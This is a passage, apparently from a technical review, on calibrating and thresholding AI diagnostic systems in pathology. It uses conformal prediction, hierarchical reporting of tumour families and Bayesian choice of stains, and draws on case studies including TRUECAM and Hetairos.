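Suppose a system examines 1,000 tumours, 950 of common types and 50 of one rare type. If its prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for all the common tumours but none of the rare ones, its overall coverage is 95%, which meets the target even though the system fails every patient with the rare type. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explains that this happens because overall coverage is an average of the coverage for each type, weighted by how common the type is.

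Real models show milder versions of the same problem. Ding and colleagues applied the standard method to ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 89.8% overall, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. In Mehrtens and colleagues' test on seven skin conditions, the sets covered ordinary moles more often than the target required and melanomas less often, even though melanoma is the more dangerous diagnosis to miss.

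The remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each tumour type from the calibration cases of that type alone, which gives each type its own 95% guarantee. These guarantees hold even if the tumour mix changes, provided that each type still looks the same on the slide, so they suit a hospital with an unusual mix of patients.

But every type then needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases of its own, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 99 for 99%. Suppose the developers have only 12 confirmed cases of a rare lung tumour. The cut-off would be the thirteenth score, which does not exist, so the system includes the rare tumour in every set and can never list adenocarcinoma alone, however clear the slide is. A type with just enough cases has a usable but erratic cut-off. Ding and colleagues calculate that with 10 cases and a 90% target, there is an 11% chance that the real coverage for that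 type is below 80%.

Ding and colleagues propose pooling types whose scores behave similarly and calculating one cut-off for each pool. On four image collections, this usually gave better per-type coverage than the standard method, and smaller prediction sets than a separate cut-off for each type. The coverage guarantee applies to each pool as a whole, so coverage for a single type can still be poor. The method can't assign a type with almost no calibration cases to a pool, so that type gets the cut-off calculated from all types together. *Predicted Class Correction* aims to estimate a cut-off for types with no calibration cases, but guarantees only overall coverage.

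Developers may never collect 19 spare cases of the rarest tumours, such as *CIC*-rearranged sarcoma, and without them they have no statistical basis for excluding the type from a set. It is more honest to keep such a type off the list of names and rely on the familiarity check and expert review than to claim 95% coverage for it.

### Prostate biopsies in 2022

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test of conformal prediction in pathology. The team trained an AI system on most of 7,788 prostate biopsies from 1,192 men in a Swedish screening trial and kept 837 for calibration. They set separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

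On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the AI system alone made 14 errors, ten of which were missed cancers. With conformal prediction, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist because the prediction set contained both answers. On 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 biopsies (80%).

The group behind the second result included 108 benign biopsies, among them several conditions that imitate cancer. The system cleared none of these biopsies, flagging 106 and wrongly calling the other two cancer. All its correct answers in the group were for rare forms of cancer. Flagging is the safe response to tissue that the system has barely seen, but it saved pathologists very little work on these cases.

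A separate 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 calibration cases for each answer, but Olsson and colleagues had 471 benign biopsies and 366 cancers. With the $n+1$ correction, every prediction set would have contained both answers. Their description of the method does not mention the correction, and omitting it would explain how the system could exclude an answer. The 99.9% is therefore better understood as a very strict cut-off than as a guarantee. The observed rate of one error in 794 biopsies is still a good result.

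Error rates also exceeded their targets on slides from a different scanner and from two outside laboratories. Olsson and colleagues calculated that a hospital comparing its scores with those from calibration would need 49 cases to notice the change for the new scanner, and 10 and 12 cases for the two laboratories. It could therefore check for a serious mismatch within days of installing a system.

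### TRUECAM and lung cancer

TRUECAM applies conformal prediction to the two lung cancer subtypes in the example. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in June 2026, and the figures below come from the preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*. It adds three parts to an existing classifier:

- A spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process changes the network so that slides that differ a lot also get very different descriptions. Its last layer then becomes less certain as a slide moves away from the training data, which helps to detect tumours outside the model's list.
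- A filter removes ambiguous tiles. The researchers sorted the training tiles into three clusters and found one that was mostly adenocarcinoma, one that was mostly squamous carcinoma and one that was mixed. They discarded the mixed cluster, about two-thirds of all tiles, and retrained the model on the rest.
- Conformal prediction turns the result into a set. If the set does not contain exactly one subtype, the system withholds.

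The researchers used 941 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, one per patient. In each run they calibrated on 100 patients and tested on 89. They averaged the results over 20 trained models and 500 random splits, so the counts are not whole numbers. They tested an older image network, Inception-v3, and newer pathology foundation models, including UNI and CONCH. They also calibrated the Inception version on 100 patients from an outside collection, CPTAC, and applied it to 316 others from that collection.

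The last column below applies the cost rule to their results, with $t = 1$ and $L = 20$. Staining every patient would cost 1.00 per patient.

| Model and test patients | Coverage target | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, 89 patients | Without TRUECAM | 75.0 | 14.0 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Inception, 89 patients | 95% | 70.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 1.02 |
| Inception, 89 patients | 99% | 32.0 | 0.7 | 56.3 | 0.79 |
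| UNI, 89 patients | Without TRUECAM | 82.9 | 6.1 | 0 | 1.37 |
| UNI, 89 patients | 95% | 79.3 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 0.88 |
| UNI, 89 patients | 99% | 40.7 | 0.8 | 47.5 | 0.71 |
| Inception, 316 outside patients | 95% | 202.8 | 13.7 | 99.5 | 1.18 |
| Inception, 316 outside patients | 99% | 90.1 | 4.3 | 221.6 | 0.97 |

At a 95% target, TRUECAM reduces the Inception version's errors from 14 to fewer than 4 and withholds the subtype for about 15 patients. At 99%, the Inception version makes fewer than one error but withholds the subtype for 63% of patients. The better foundation models withhold it for about half of patients at that level, with CONCH doing so for 44.9 of the 89.

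Even so, the 95% version of Inception costs slightly more than staining everyone. A 95% coverage target allows wrong names for up to 5% of all patients, and at 20 each, those errors can cost as much as staining every patient. The 0.95 in the cost rule is much stricter because it limits the risk for each named patient. A developer who uses the cost rule's 0.95 as a coverage target will name too many tumours. For these costs, the 99% target is better with every model in the table.

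On the outside patients, the system kept its error close to the target, but only by withholding the subtype for 31% of them instead of 16%. At these costs, it would save almost nothing there. Real savings would be even lower in small biopsies, because poorly differentiated tumours need stains regardless of the model's confidence.

Zhang and colleagues also mixed in an equal number of slides from other cancers, such as bladder cancer. Coverage fell from 95% to 47.8% because the model could not list the correct diagnosis for half the patients. When the unfamiliarity cut-off was set to catch 99% of the slides from other cancers, the Inception version also rejected 39% of the lung cancers. To reject fewer, the researchers combined a looser cut-off with a stricter conformal one, which widens the sets to allow for any slides from other cancers that the looser cut-off misses. Coverage then returned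 to about 95%, but the system withheld the subtype for more patients.

TRUECAM distinguishes only two subtypes, and the researchers did not test it with pathologists making the final diagnosis. Slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas come mostly from surgically removed tumours, which contain far more tissue than a needle biopsy.

### How thresholds go wrong

A common mistake is to choose the threshold on the same cases used to measure performance. The threshold then partly fits chance features of those cases, so the reported performance is better than the system will achieve on new patients. In *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, a study of infant videos, a threshold chosen on the test set gave a false-positive rate of 10%. A threshold chosen on separate validation data gave 24.6% on the same test set, with nearly the same sensitivity.

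The bias shrinks with more data but remains even with 1,000 participants. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* simulated studies of different sizes in which researchers picked the best cut-off from their own data. They overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 with 1,000. Datasets for rare tumour types are closer in size to the smaller studies. Developers should set the threshold on one group of patients and report results on another, as Dolezal and colleagues did with their lung model.

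Developers often add extra cases of a rare tumour to a test set so that they have enough to study, but this can make the system's error rate look lower than it will be in a clinic. Suppose a system names a rare sarcoma in 90% of the patients who have it and in 1% of those who don't. In a test set of 500 patients with the sarcoma and 500 without, it gives the name 455 times and is wrong 5 times, or about 1% of the time. In a clinic where 20 of 1,000 patients have the sarcoma, the same system with the same threshold gives the name about 28 times and is wrong about 10 times, or 35% of the time. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found similar problems across 30 medical image tasks, and recommends resetting the decision rule at each new site as well as correcting the probabilities for its mix of diagnoses.

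Thresholds also go out of date, as studies of breast X-rays show. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. The new images differed enough that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that setting a separate threshold for each make of machine cut the number of mammograms flagged by the AI by nearly a third. Pathology laboratories should expect similar effects when they change a scanner, a stain supplier or the version of the model.

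A laboratory stains the tumours for which the system withholds a subtype, but it may never stain the others, so errors among them stay hidden. To check its threshold after installation, the laboratory therefore needs to stain a random sample of the tumours that the system subtyped, and to repeat the check whenever the scanner, the stain or the model changes.

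## Reporting a tumour family and a short list instead

A system that withholds a subtype can still report the tumour family and the likely candidates. In the example biopsy, the model cannot choose between adenocarcinoma and squamous carcinoma, but both are non-small-cell lung carcinomas, and the probability that the tumour is one or the other is 0.62 + 0.33 = 0.95. The system can report non-small-cell lung carcinoma, list the two subtypes and ask for the stains that distinguish them.

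### Adding up the probabilities

The calculation needs a tree that places each subtype under its family and every family under a single root. A tumour has only one subtype, so the probability of a family $F$ is the sum over its members:

$$P(F) = \sum_{k \in F} p_k.$$

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, use this sum in a rule they call climbing. The software starts at the most probable subtype and moves up the tree one level at a time until the probability reaches the threshold. For the example biopsy, a threshold of 0.60 gives "adenocarcinoma", 0.90 gives "non-small-cell carcinoma" and 0.99 gives no diagnosis. Goren and colleagues apply temperature scaling first, because errors in the subtype probabilities can add up in the family total.

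They also show how to set the threshold from confirmed cases. For each case, the software finds the lowest threshold at which the climbing answer would have been correct, with the right family counted as correct. If the example biopsy turned out to be squamous, the answer would be wrong at any threshold up to 0.62 and right just above it. The software then sorts these values and picks one by rank, as in conformal prediction, to get a threshold for the chosen accuracy. In tests on 1,115 classifiers of everyday photographs, accuracy came within 0.02 percentage points of a 95% target on average. Compared with refusing uncertain cases outright, climbing cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by about 15%.

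Because a correct family counts as a right answer, a system could meet its accuracy target by naming only broad families. Goren and colleagues also measure how specific each answer is. If a family contains $m$ of the $n$ subtypes on the list, its specificity is $1 - \ln m / \ln n$. A family of three on a list of 102 scores 0.76, a single subtype scores 1, and the root, which contains every subtype, scores 0. This measure does not account for treatment and prognosis, which can differ greatly within a family.

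Laboratories that use methylation profiling already report this way. In *Practical implementation of DNA methylation and copy-number-based CNS tumor diagnostics*, Capper, Stichel and colleagues (2018) give the example of a glioblastoma that scores 0.60 for one subclass and 0.20, 0.07, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 for five others. No subclass reaches their threshold of 0.9, but the six scores add up to 0.93, so they accept the family. They also name the highest-scoring subclass if it scores at least 0.5, a cut-off they describe as "chosen arbitrarily".

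A system can also answer much more often when it reports the family. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, ran a later version of the same classifier on 75 children's brain tumours. With a threshold of 0.9, it placed 79% in a broad family but only 59% in a subclass. Another classifier in the study, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave three non-tumour lesions scores above 0.9 for low-grade glioma. Reporting the family instead cannot correct that kind of error, so a system still needs the familiarity check described earlier.

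### When the candidates belong to different families

Reporting a broader category works badly when the leading candidates are far apart in the classification tree. Suppose a model gives glioblastoma a probability of 0.50 and lymphoma 0.46. The narrowest category that covers both may be "brain tumour", which the surgeon already knew. Listing both tumours is far more useful because a pathologist can order stains to tell them apart.

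Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, present two algorithms with a coverage guarantee. One returns a single family or subtype. The other can return a list that combines several parts of the tree, which gives smaller sets but requires a harder search. People may also find structured lists easier to use. In a user study, *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) found that annotators significantly preferred prediction sets that followed a hierarchy to sets that ignored it.

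A short list can also alert doctors to an urgent possibility. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* describes a breast cancer patient for whom the label "indeterminate" alone would have led to more tests and delayed treatment. The prediction set also contained triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, so doctors could have pursued both possibilities at once.

### Hetairos

The most extensive test of these ideas on tumour slides used Hetairos, an AI system built by a team led from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) and Heidelberg University Hospital. *Nature Cancer* published the results in June 2026. From an H&E slide, Hetairos estimates the probability of each of 102 subtypes of brain and spinal tumour, which its developers group into 34 families. The study covered 9,606 patients and more than 11,000 slides from 11 centres on four continents.

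The training labels came from methylation profiling. The developers merged the 184 classes of the Heidelberg methylation classifier into 102, combining those whose difference has no established clinical importance. They trained on 4,803 slides from Heidelberg and average the probabilities of ten separately trained copies of the model. Users can add the patient's age and the tumour's location, which together raised accuracy from 72% to 75%.

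*Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model for predicting central nervous system* calls an answer "high confidence" if its probability is above 0.5. On 1,102 Heidelberg slides kept out of training, 70% of answers were high confidence. Of those, 88% were correct and 94% were in the correct family, so about half of the errors were between subtypes in the same family. Below 0.5, only 46% of answers were correct, and the wrong ones were often in a different family.

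In the low-confidence group, the short list was more useful than the single answer. The correct subtype was among the top three for 71% of these slides, so the pathologist could usually narrow 102 possibilities to three. For the other 29%, a pathologist who tested only for those three would miss the true diagnosis. Three is also an arbitrary length. A prediction set would suit this purpose better because it would grow longer for harder slides.

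The test at outside centres used 1,796 slides. Low-confidence answers rose from 30% to 45%, and overall accuracy fell from 75% to 68%. Accuracy within each group hardly changed. High-confidence answers were correct 87% of the time and gave the correct tumour family 96% of the time. Low-confidence answers were correct 45% of the time, and the correct subtype was again in the top three 71% of the time. Most of the fall in overall accuracy therefore came from the larger share of low-confidence slides, which a laboratory would test anyway.

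Across the outside centres, average confidence fell for 59 of the 79 tumour types examined, while accuracy matched or exceeded the stated confidence. A well-calibrated system should respond to unfamiliar slides this way. Because of the lower confidence, a hospital that tests every low-confidence case would test 45 of every 100 patients instead of 30.

Another collection, the Digital Brain Tumour Atlas, had 3,110 slides with pathologists' diagnoses but no methylation results. Hetairos gave high-confidence answers for half of them, and 85.6% of those answers were correct. The developers report 50.2% accuracy for the other half, but they left out 190 slides whose true diagnosis was not on Hetairos's list. Counting those as errors lowers the figure to about 44%.

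### The prospective run

Between August 2024 and June 2025, the developers ran Hetairos alongside routine diagnosis in Heidelberg on 210 cases that needed molecular testing. The pathologists did not see its answers. They reached their diagnoses by combining the slide, stains, methylation profiling and sequencing. Diagnosis took 12 days on average across the department's cases and about 16 days when molecular tests were needed. Hetairos took 12 minutes per slide after scanning.

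Of the 133 high-confidence answers, 120 (90%) were correct, compared with 35 of the 77 low-confidence answers (45%). The developers also tested Hetairos on two groups of older cases in which methylation profiling had failed. In one group the result had been inconclusive, and in the other the samples had been too small to test.

| Cases | High-confidence answers correct | Low-confidence answers correct |
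|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg slides kept out of training | 670 of 763 (88%) | 156 of 339 (46%) |
| Outside centres | 867 of 996 (87%) | 360 of 800 (45%) |
| Prospective run, all cases | 120 of 133 (90%) | 35 of 77 (45%) |
| Prospective run, clear methylation result | 100 of 106 (94%) | not reported separately |
| Prospective run, weak methylation result | 20 of 27 (74%) | not reported separately |
| Older cases, inconclusive methylation result | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |
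| Older cases, too little tissue for methylation | 64 of 65 (98%) | 12 of 31 (39%) |

### Where high confidence is least reliable

Seven of the 13 wrong high-confidence answers in the prospective run came from the 27 cases with weak methylation results. Across these and the older inconclusive cases, high-confidence answers were correct in 36 of 51 cases (71%). The numbers are small, and the true accuracy for the 27 cases could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 87%. Still, high-confidence answers were often wrong in both groups, and these are the cases where a pathologist would most want a second opinion.

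The larger tests could not reveal this problem because the developers had mostly excluded such tumours. Both the Heidelberg validation set and the comparison with pathologists contained only slides with a methylation score above 0.8. The main test at outside centres left out 584 slides that scored lower. The 88% and 87% therefore apply to tumours with a clear methylation pattern.

Scarce tissue does not seem to be the cause, since 64 of 65 high-confidence answers were correct when the sample was too small for methylation profiling. Those cases may have been easier than most, because the developers included a case only if other markers, such as a characteristic mutation, had settled the diagnosis. More likely, some tumours do not fit any listed type well. Hetairos learned its categories from the methylation classifier, so it would have trouble with the same tumours.

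The developers present these cases as a strength, with some justification. In the 27 prospective cases, the methylation classifier's best guess was correct 19 times, about as often as Hetairos. In the 24 older cases, it was correct 11 times, against 16 for Hetairos. The two methods agreed in 18 of the prospective cases and were correct in 16 of those. In the 9 where they disagreed, Hetairos was correct in 4 and the classifier in 3. Agreement between the slide and a weak methylation result is therefore useful evidence, but a disagreement calls for another test, such as sequencing.

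A laboratory cannot use this distinction to decide whether to order methylation profiling, because it only learns that a result is weak after running the test. In the prospective run, about one in five high-confidence answers belonged to this less reliable group.

### The comparison with neuropathologists

The developers also gave 210 slides to Hetairos and to five board-certified neuropathologists, who chose up to three diagnoses from a menu of the 102 subtypes. Hetairos's first choice was correct for 68% of the slides. The neuropathologists averaged 30%, with individual scores from 18% to 36%. The gap was slightly smaller when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top three choices counted, with Hetairos at 84% and the neuropathologists at 50%.

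The neuropathologists had no stains, scans or clinical history, and did not know the patient's age or where in the brain the tumour was, so these figures do not measure how well they diagnose patients. Hetairos also worked from the slide alone in this comparison, which made it a fair test of reading slides. But the neuropathologists had to name molecular subtypes that they would not normally try to identify without further tests. In Heidelberg's routine work, appearance and antibody stains settle about 70% of cases.

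The selection of slides also affected the result. Each subtype contributed one to three slides, so rare tumours were much more common than in a clinic. The neuropathologists did about as well as Hetairos on subtypes with fewer than ten training cases. They identified two of three metastatic melanomas and the only teratoma, types that Hetairos mostly got wrong.

### Rare types and the reviewers' objections

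Hetairos's average confidence was below 0.25 for 12 subtypes, all of which had fewer than 20 training cases. A reviewer in Nature Cancer's *Peer Review File* argued that the model's broad usefulness was uncertain because it seemed accurate only for common tumours that are easier to diagnose. Giving the model extra copies of rare cases and varying the slide colours had barely helped.

The developers replied that some subtypes had fewer than five training cases and that such tumours make up a very small share of patients. They also said that Hetairos gives rare tumours low confidence, which sends them for molecular testing, and that it can distinguish medulloblastoma subtypes that otherwise need a molecular test. Telling these subtypes apart matters because their prognoses differ. In a separate analysis, three-year survival was 58% for patients whose tumours Hetairos assigned to the group 3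 subtype and 100% for the seven whose tumours it assigned to the WNT-activated subtype.

Another reviewer asked for accuracy averaged over tumour types, so that a rare type counts as much as a common one. This was 47% on the Heidelberg slides and 39% at outside centres. Even among high-confidence answers, it was 66% and 56%. These averages are rough because many types had only a few test slides, but they weaken the developers' reply. Many rare tumours receive low-confidence answers, but those that receive a high-confidence answer are often misdiagnosed, usually as a more common type.

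The first reviewer also objected that the developers had not fixed the fall in confidence at outside centres. The developers attributed the fall to differences in staining, slide preparation and scanners, and argued that lower confidence had prevented overconfident errors. The accuracy figures support that argument, but the extra tests remain a drawback.

The same reviewer asked whether doctors should trust Hetairos or the methylation classifier when they disagree. The developers answered that the neuropathologist decides, using all the tests. They added that when methylation gave a low-confidence result, Hetairos's high-confidence answers had matched the final diagnosis in 89% of cases. That figure fits only the 18 cases in which the two methods agreed. Across all 27 cases, Hetairos matched the final diagnosis in 74%.

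The second reviewer also suggested measuring how much of Hetairos's uncertainty came from the slides and how much from limited training. The entropy formula attributed more than 85% to the slides, which would suggest that more training data could not help much. The developers considered this result misleading because accuracy kept rising as they added training cases.

Tumour types also differed in how much they gained from more data. Hetairos identified pituitary adenoma almost perfectly after one or two training cases, but after 60 it still often mistook one type of high-grade glioma without an *IDH* mutation for glioblastoma. More slides may help with many rare tumours, but those that closely resemble another type, as this glioma does, probably need a molecular test.

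In response to an earlier review, the developers tried picking the best subtype within the predicted family and training a separate model for each family. Neither approach consistently beat the original model. By contrast, *Hierarchical Classification for Improved Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026) reports better accuracy for both families and subtypes after building the tumour hierarchy into training. Adding up an existing model's subtype probabilities within each family requires no retraining, so it is the sensible place to start.

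Both reviewers had valid points. The second reviewer thought the study was strong and accepted the final revision, but had agreed in the previous round that problems with rare tumour types, outside centres and conflicts with methylation results remained unsolved.

### What a threshold of 0.5 implies

Under the cost rule, a threshold of 0.5 implies that a wrong diagnosis does only twice as much harm as a test. Methylation profiling costs about €400. If that were the test's only harm, using this threshold would mean valuing the harm of a wrong brain tumour diagnosis at €800. Counting the delay and the tissue used raises both figures, but the ratio is still hard to defend because a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong operation or drug.

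If a wrong name does as much harm as 20 tests, the 13 errors among the 133 high-confidence answers in the prospective run would do as much harm as 260 tests, while testing all 133 patients would take only 133. Testing is most worthwhile for answers just above the threshold. At a confidence of 0.55, the expected harm of naming the tumour equals that of 0.45 × 20 = 9 tests, or somewhat less if Hetairos is underconfident at that level.

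The same threshold is much easier to justify for choosing which test to run first. If the suggested subtype is wrong, the laboratory has wasted a stain or a single-gene test and a few days, which may well be no more than twice as bad as going straight to the broader test. Even an answer below 0.5 can help, as the short lists show. The developers see this as the system's main role. In DKFZ's *AI Diagnoses Brain Tumors in Minutes Instead of Weeks*, Felix Sahm, one of the project's leaders, says that Hetairos should complement and speed up molecular analysis, not replace it.

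The WHO criteria require a molecular result for a final diagnosis of many of Hetairos's subtypes, so a high-confidence answer can support only a "probable" subtype. A laboratory could make that label safer by adding the family condition that Capper and colleagues use, which requires a family total of at least 0.9 and a subtype score of at least 0.5.

One of Hetairos's published sample reports gives a probability of 0.47 to *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma and 0.40 to glioblastoma, so neither subtype reaches 0.5. Both are adult-type diffuse gliomas, so that family has a probability of at least 0.87. At a family threshold of 0.85, the system would report the family, list both candidates and request an *IDH* test. At 0.90, it could report the family only if other members added at least 0.03, but it would still list both candidates and request the test.

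## Choosing which test to recommend

A test is worth ordering only if its result could change the short list of possible subtypes. A system can estimate whether it could from the model's probabilities and published figures for how often each tumour type gives each result, before a technician cuts another section.

### How far p40 and TTF-1 move the probabilities

Bayes' rule combines the two. If the model gives diagnosis $k$ a probability $p_k$, and a share $P(r \mid k)$ of such tumours give the result $r$, the probability of $k$ after that result is

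$$P(k \mid r) = \frac{p_k\,P(r \mid k)}{\sum_j p_j\,P(r \mid j)}.$$

For the example biopsy, the obvious stains are p40, a marker of squamous carcinoma, and TTF-1, a marker of adenocarcinoma.

| Diagnosis | Probability from the slide | Positive for p40 | Positive for TTF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma | 0.62 | 3% | 96% |
| Squamous carcinoma | 0.33 | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 30% (assumed) | 30% (assumed) |

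Most of these rates come from *Diagnostic Utility of Immunohistochemistry in Lung Carcinoma Subtyping*, which found no p40 outside squamous carcinoma. *Characterization of Nonsmall Cell Lung Carcinoma in Limited Biopsy Samples* also found none in 71 adenocarcinomas. But a rate of zero would be unsafe in the formula, because one stray positive would then rule out adenocarcinoma whatever the slide looked like. The 3% used instead comes from an earlier study, cited in the second paper, that reported 97% specificity for p40. The figures for "anything else" are guesses, since that category mixes tumours that stain very differently.

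Suppose the laboratory stains only for p40 and the result is positive. Multiplying the prior probability of each diagnosis by its chance of a positive p40 gives 0.62 × 0.03 = 0.019 for adenocarcinoma, 0.33 × 0.935 = 0.309 for squamous carcinoma and 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015 for anything else. These add up to 0.342, so the probability of squamous carcinoma is 0.309 / 0.342 = 0.90. If p40 is negative, the probability of adenocarcinoma is 0.91. With TTF-1 alone, the probability of adenocarcinoma is 0.94 after a positive result, and the probability of squamous carcinoma is 0.84 after a negative one.

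None of these four results reaches the 0.95 that the cost rule requires. The pathologist would need both stains whichever came first, so the system should request them together. The table shows the possible outcomes, assuming the two stains vary independently within each tumour type.

| p40 | TTF-1 | How often | Adenocarcinoma | Squamous carcinoma | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Positive | 59% | 0.98 | under 0.01 | 0.02 |
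| Positive | Negative | 30% | under 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Negative | Negative | 7% | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Positive | Positive | 4% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

About 89% of such biopsies would get a clear answer, and those answers hold up even if the model is badly calibrated. At the second hospital described earlier, where the slide probabilities were 0.37 and 0.58 instead, the two clear results still give final probabilities of 0.96 for adenocarcinoma and 0.98 for squamous carcinoma. The unclear results depend much more on the slide probabilities. If both stains were negative there, squamous carcinoma would be the most likely subtype, at 0.48.

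The choice of antibody also matters. p63, an older squamous marker, stained 9 of the 71 adenocarcinomas in *Characterization*. In the example, the probability of adenocarcinoma would be 0.20 after a positive p63, compared with 0.05 after a positive p40.

Staining rates also differ between laboratories, sometimes widely. *Accuracy of Classifying Lung Carcinoma Using Immunohistochemical Markers on Limited Biopsy Material* examined 57 core biopsies and reports a sensitivity of 78.9% and a specificity of 50% for TTF-1. With those rates, a positive TTF-1 would raise the probability of adenocarcinoma from 0.62 to only 0.73. The series is small, and its specificity is far below what most studies find, but a hospital should use rates from its own confirmed cases if it has enough of them.

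### Comparing tests before ordering one

To rank several possible tests, a system can calculate how much each would reduce the entropy of the list on average:

$$I(T) = H(p) - \sum_r P(r)\,H(p \mid r).$$

The example list has an entropy of 0.81. On average, p40 would reduce it by 0.45, TTF-1 by 0.44, and both together by 0.58. The combined reduction is less than the sum because the two stains provide much the same information.

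An accurate stain may reduce uncertainty very little if the tumour it detects is unlikely. In *Diagnostic Utility*, synaptophysin identified neuroendocrine tumours perfectly, though in only a few cases. If such tumours have a probability of 0.02 in the example, the stain will come back negative 98 times in 100, and a negative result will raise the probability of adenocarcinoma only from 0.62 to 0.63. The expected reduction in entropy is 0.10 at most. It would make sense to order synaptophysin only if the slide itself suggested a neuroendocrine tumour.

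*Profiling and classification tree applied to renal epithelial tumours* applied a similar idea to whole panels. The researchers stained 309 kidney tumours with 12 antibodies and used classification trees to look for the smallest subset that still separated the four types. A classification tree picks the stain that best splits the cases, then repeats this within each resulting group, so the second stain can depend on the result of the first.

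But entropy doesn't measure consequences. A test scores the same for separating two subtypes with identical treatment as for separating two that need different drugs. Scoring tests by the harms from the cost rule is better. If a wrong name counts as 20, a round of stains as 1 and the further work after an unclear result as 5, ordering the pair has an average harm of about 2.0 per patient: 1 for the stains, 0.46 for the wrong names that remain and 0.55 for the unclear cases. Naming adenocarcinoma from the slide has an average harm of 7.6.

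### Keeping "anything else" in the sum

Out of 1,000 patients like the example, about 889 would get a clear result and a named subtype, and about 23 of those names would be wrong. About 21 of the 23 patients would have a tumour from the "anything else" group. If a system left out this group and divided its 0.05 between the two main candidates, it would report a probability above 0.99 after either clear result, without accounting for those 21 patients.

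One of them could be NUT carcinoma, a rare and very aggressive cancer in which a gene called *NUTM1* has broken and joined another gene. According to *Immunotherapy and Targeting the Tumor Microenvironment*, most of these tumours in the lung stain for p40, and pathologists easily mistake them for poorly differentiated squamous carcinoma. In *Clinicopathological and molecular characterizations of pulmonary NUT midline carcinoma*, all 12 tumours were positive for the squamous markers p63 and CK5/6, and 11 were negative for TTF-1, which is the textbook pattern of squamous carcinoma.

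Suppose the example patient is young and has never smoked, and the doctors consider NUT carcinoma the only likely alternative and so assign it the whole 0.05. If 80% of NUT carcinomas stain for p40 and 11 in 12 lack TTF-1, a positive p40 with a negative TTF-1 raises the probability of NUT carcinoma from 0.05 to 0.11. These results seem to confirm squamous carcinoma, but its probability is only 0.89, below the threshold, and NUT carcinoma has not been tested for.

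An antibody against the NUT protein separates the two, and *Neuroendocrine and squamous cell phenotypes of NUT carcinoma are potential diagnostic pitfalls* considers immunohistochemistry reliable for this tumour even in small biopsies, but it is easy to forget to order the test. *Immunotherapy and Targeting the Tumor Microenvironment* advises suspecting NUT carcinoma when a young patient or a non-smoker has a poorly differentiated lung tumour, particularly if it grows fast and responds poorly to the first treatment. *Two Cases of NUT Carcinoma of the Lung* (Atsumi, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in his 20s and a woman in her 30s, and warns that the squamous areas can be too inconspicuous to help with diagnosis.

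The staining pattern of NUT carcinoma varies. *NUT Carcinoma of the Lung* describes a biopsy that stained strongly for TTF-1 and synaptophysin, which makes the tumour look like small-cell carcinoma. No fixed pair of stains can exclude NUT carcinoma, so a system needs the patient's age and smoking history to decide when to recommend a stain for the NUT protein.

### Which kind of test comes first

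When the list contains two or three look-alikes that differ in their proteins, a small IHC panel should come first, because it is the quickest ancillary test. (The earlier table of look-alike groups names the stains for each.)

When a single genetic change distinguishes the candidates, a test for that change should come next, or first if no stain can replace it. In the Hetairos report that listed both *IDH*-mutant astrocytoma and glioblastoma, the *IDH* result decides between them. A stain often still comes first, because an antibody detects the most common *IDH1* mutation.

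*Artificial intelligence empowers full-stack histopathological diagnosis and prognosis of renal cell tumor* used the same order for kidney cancers with a rearranged *TFE3* gene. Pathologists screened for them with a TFE3 stain, confirmed them with FISH and sequenced only selected cases. They recorded a tumour as "NOS" only after ruling out every recognised type using its appearance, a suitable IHC panel and, where needed, sequencing.

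Broad sequencing or methylation profiling is the better choice when many subtypes remain possible. If six sarcomas are equally likely and each has its own FISH probe, testing for one at a time would take 3.3 tests on average, even with no false negatives, and each round uses tissue and takes days. One RNA sequencing run could test for all six fusions. For brain tumours, methylation profiling compares the tumour with every class at once, so it can find a subtype missing from Hetairos's top three.

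This order has exceptions. Standard FISH misses some Ewing sarcomas, so a laboratory that can sequence quickly may reasonably go straight from CD99 to sequencing. A test can also be worth recommending because it guides treatment. *EGFR* mutations are much more common in lung adenocarcinoma than in squamous carcinoma, so a gene panel that the oncologist needs anyway may help to name the tumour.

### Saving tissue in a small biopsy

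*Highlights from the 7th Oncological Pathology Conference* summarises a talk by Ricardo Lastra of the University of Chicago on how to divide a small lung biopsy between stains and gene tests. If the tumour's appearance already shows the subtype, the pathologist should order no stains. Otherwise a limited panel with TTF-1 and p40 is often necessary, and neuroendocrine markers are justified only if the slide suggests a neuroendocrine tumour. The laboratory should also reserve sections for testing PD-L1, a protein used to guide immunotherapy, and the *ALK* gene.

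*Expert opinion on NSCLC small specimen biomarker testing* covers the steps before and after the pathologist's order:

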